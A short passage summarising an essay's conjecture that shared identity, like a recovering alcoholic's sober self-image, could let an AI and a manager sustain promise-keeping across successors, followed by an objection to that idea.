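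The essay proposes shared identity as a solution. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because being sober has become part of who she is, not because she has calculated how drinking would affect her predictions about herself. She expects her later selves to respect that identity. In the same way, the AI and the manager might both come to think of the department as one that pays what it has promised, and their successors might inherit the idea. The essay offers this only as a conjecture. An obvious weakness is that the distrustful agent in the formal example also has a consistent identity, as someone who never trusts her future selves, and that identity keeps her stuck.
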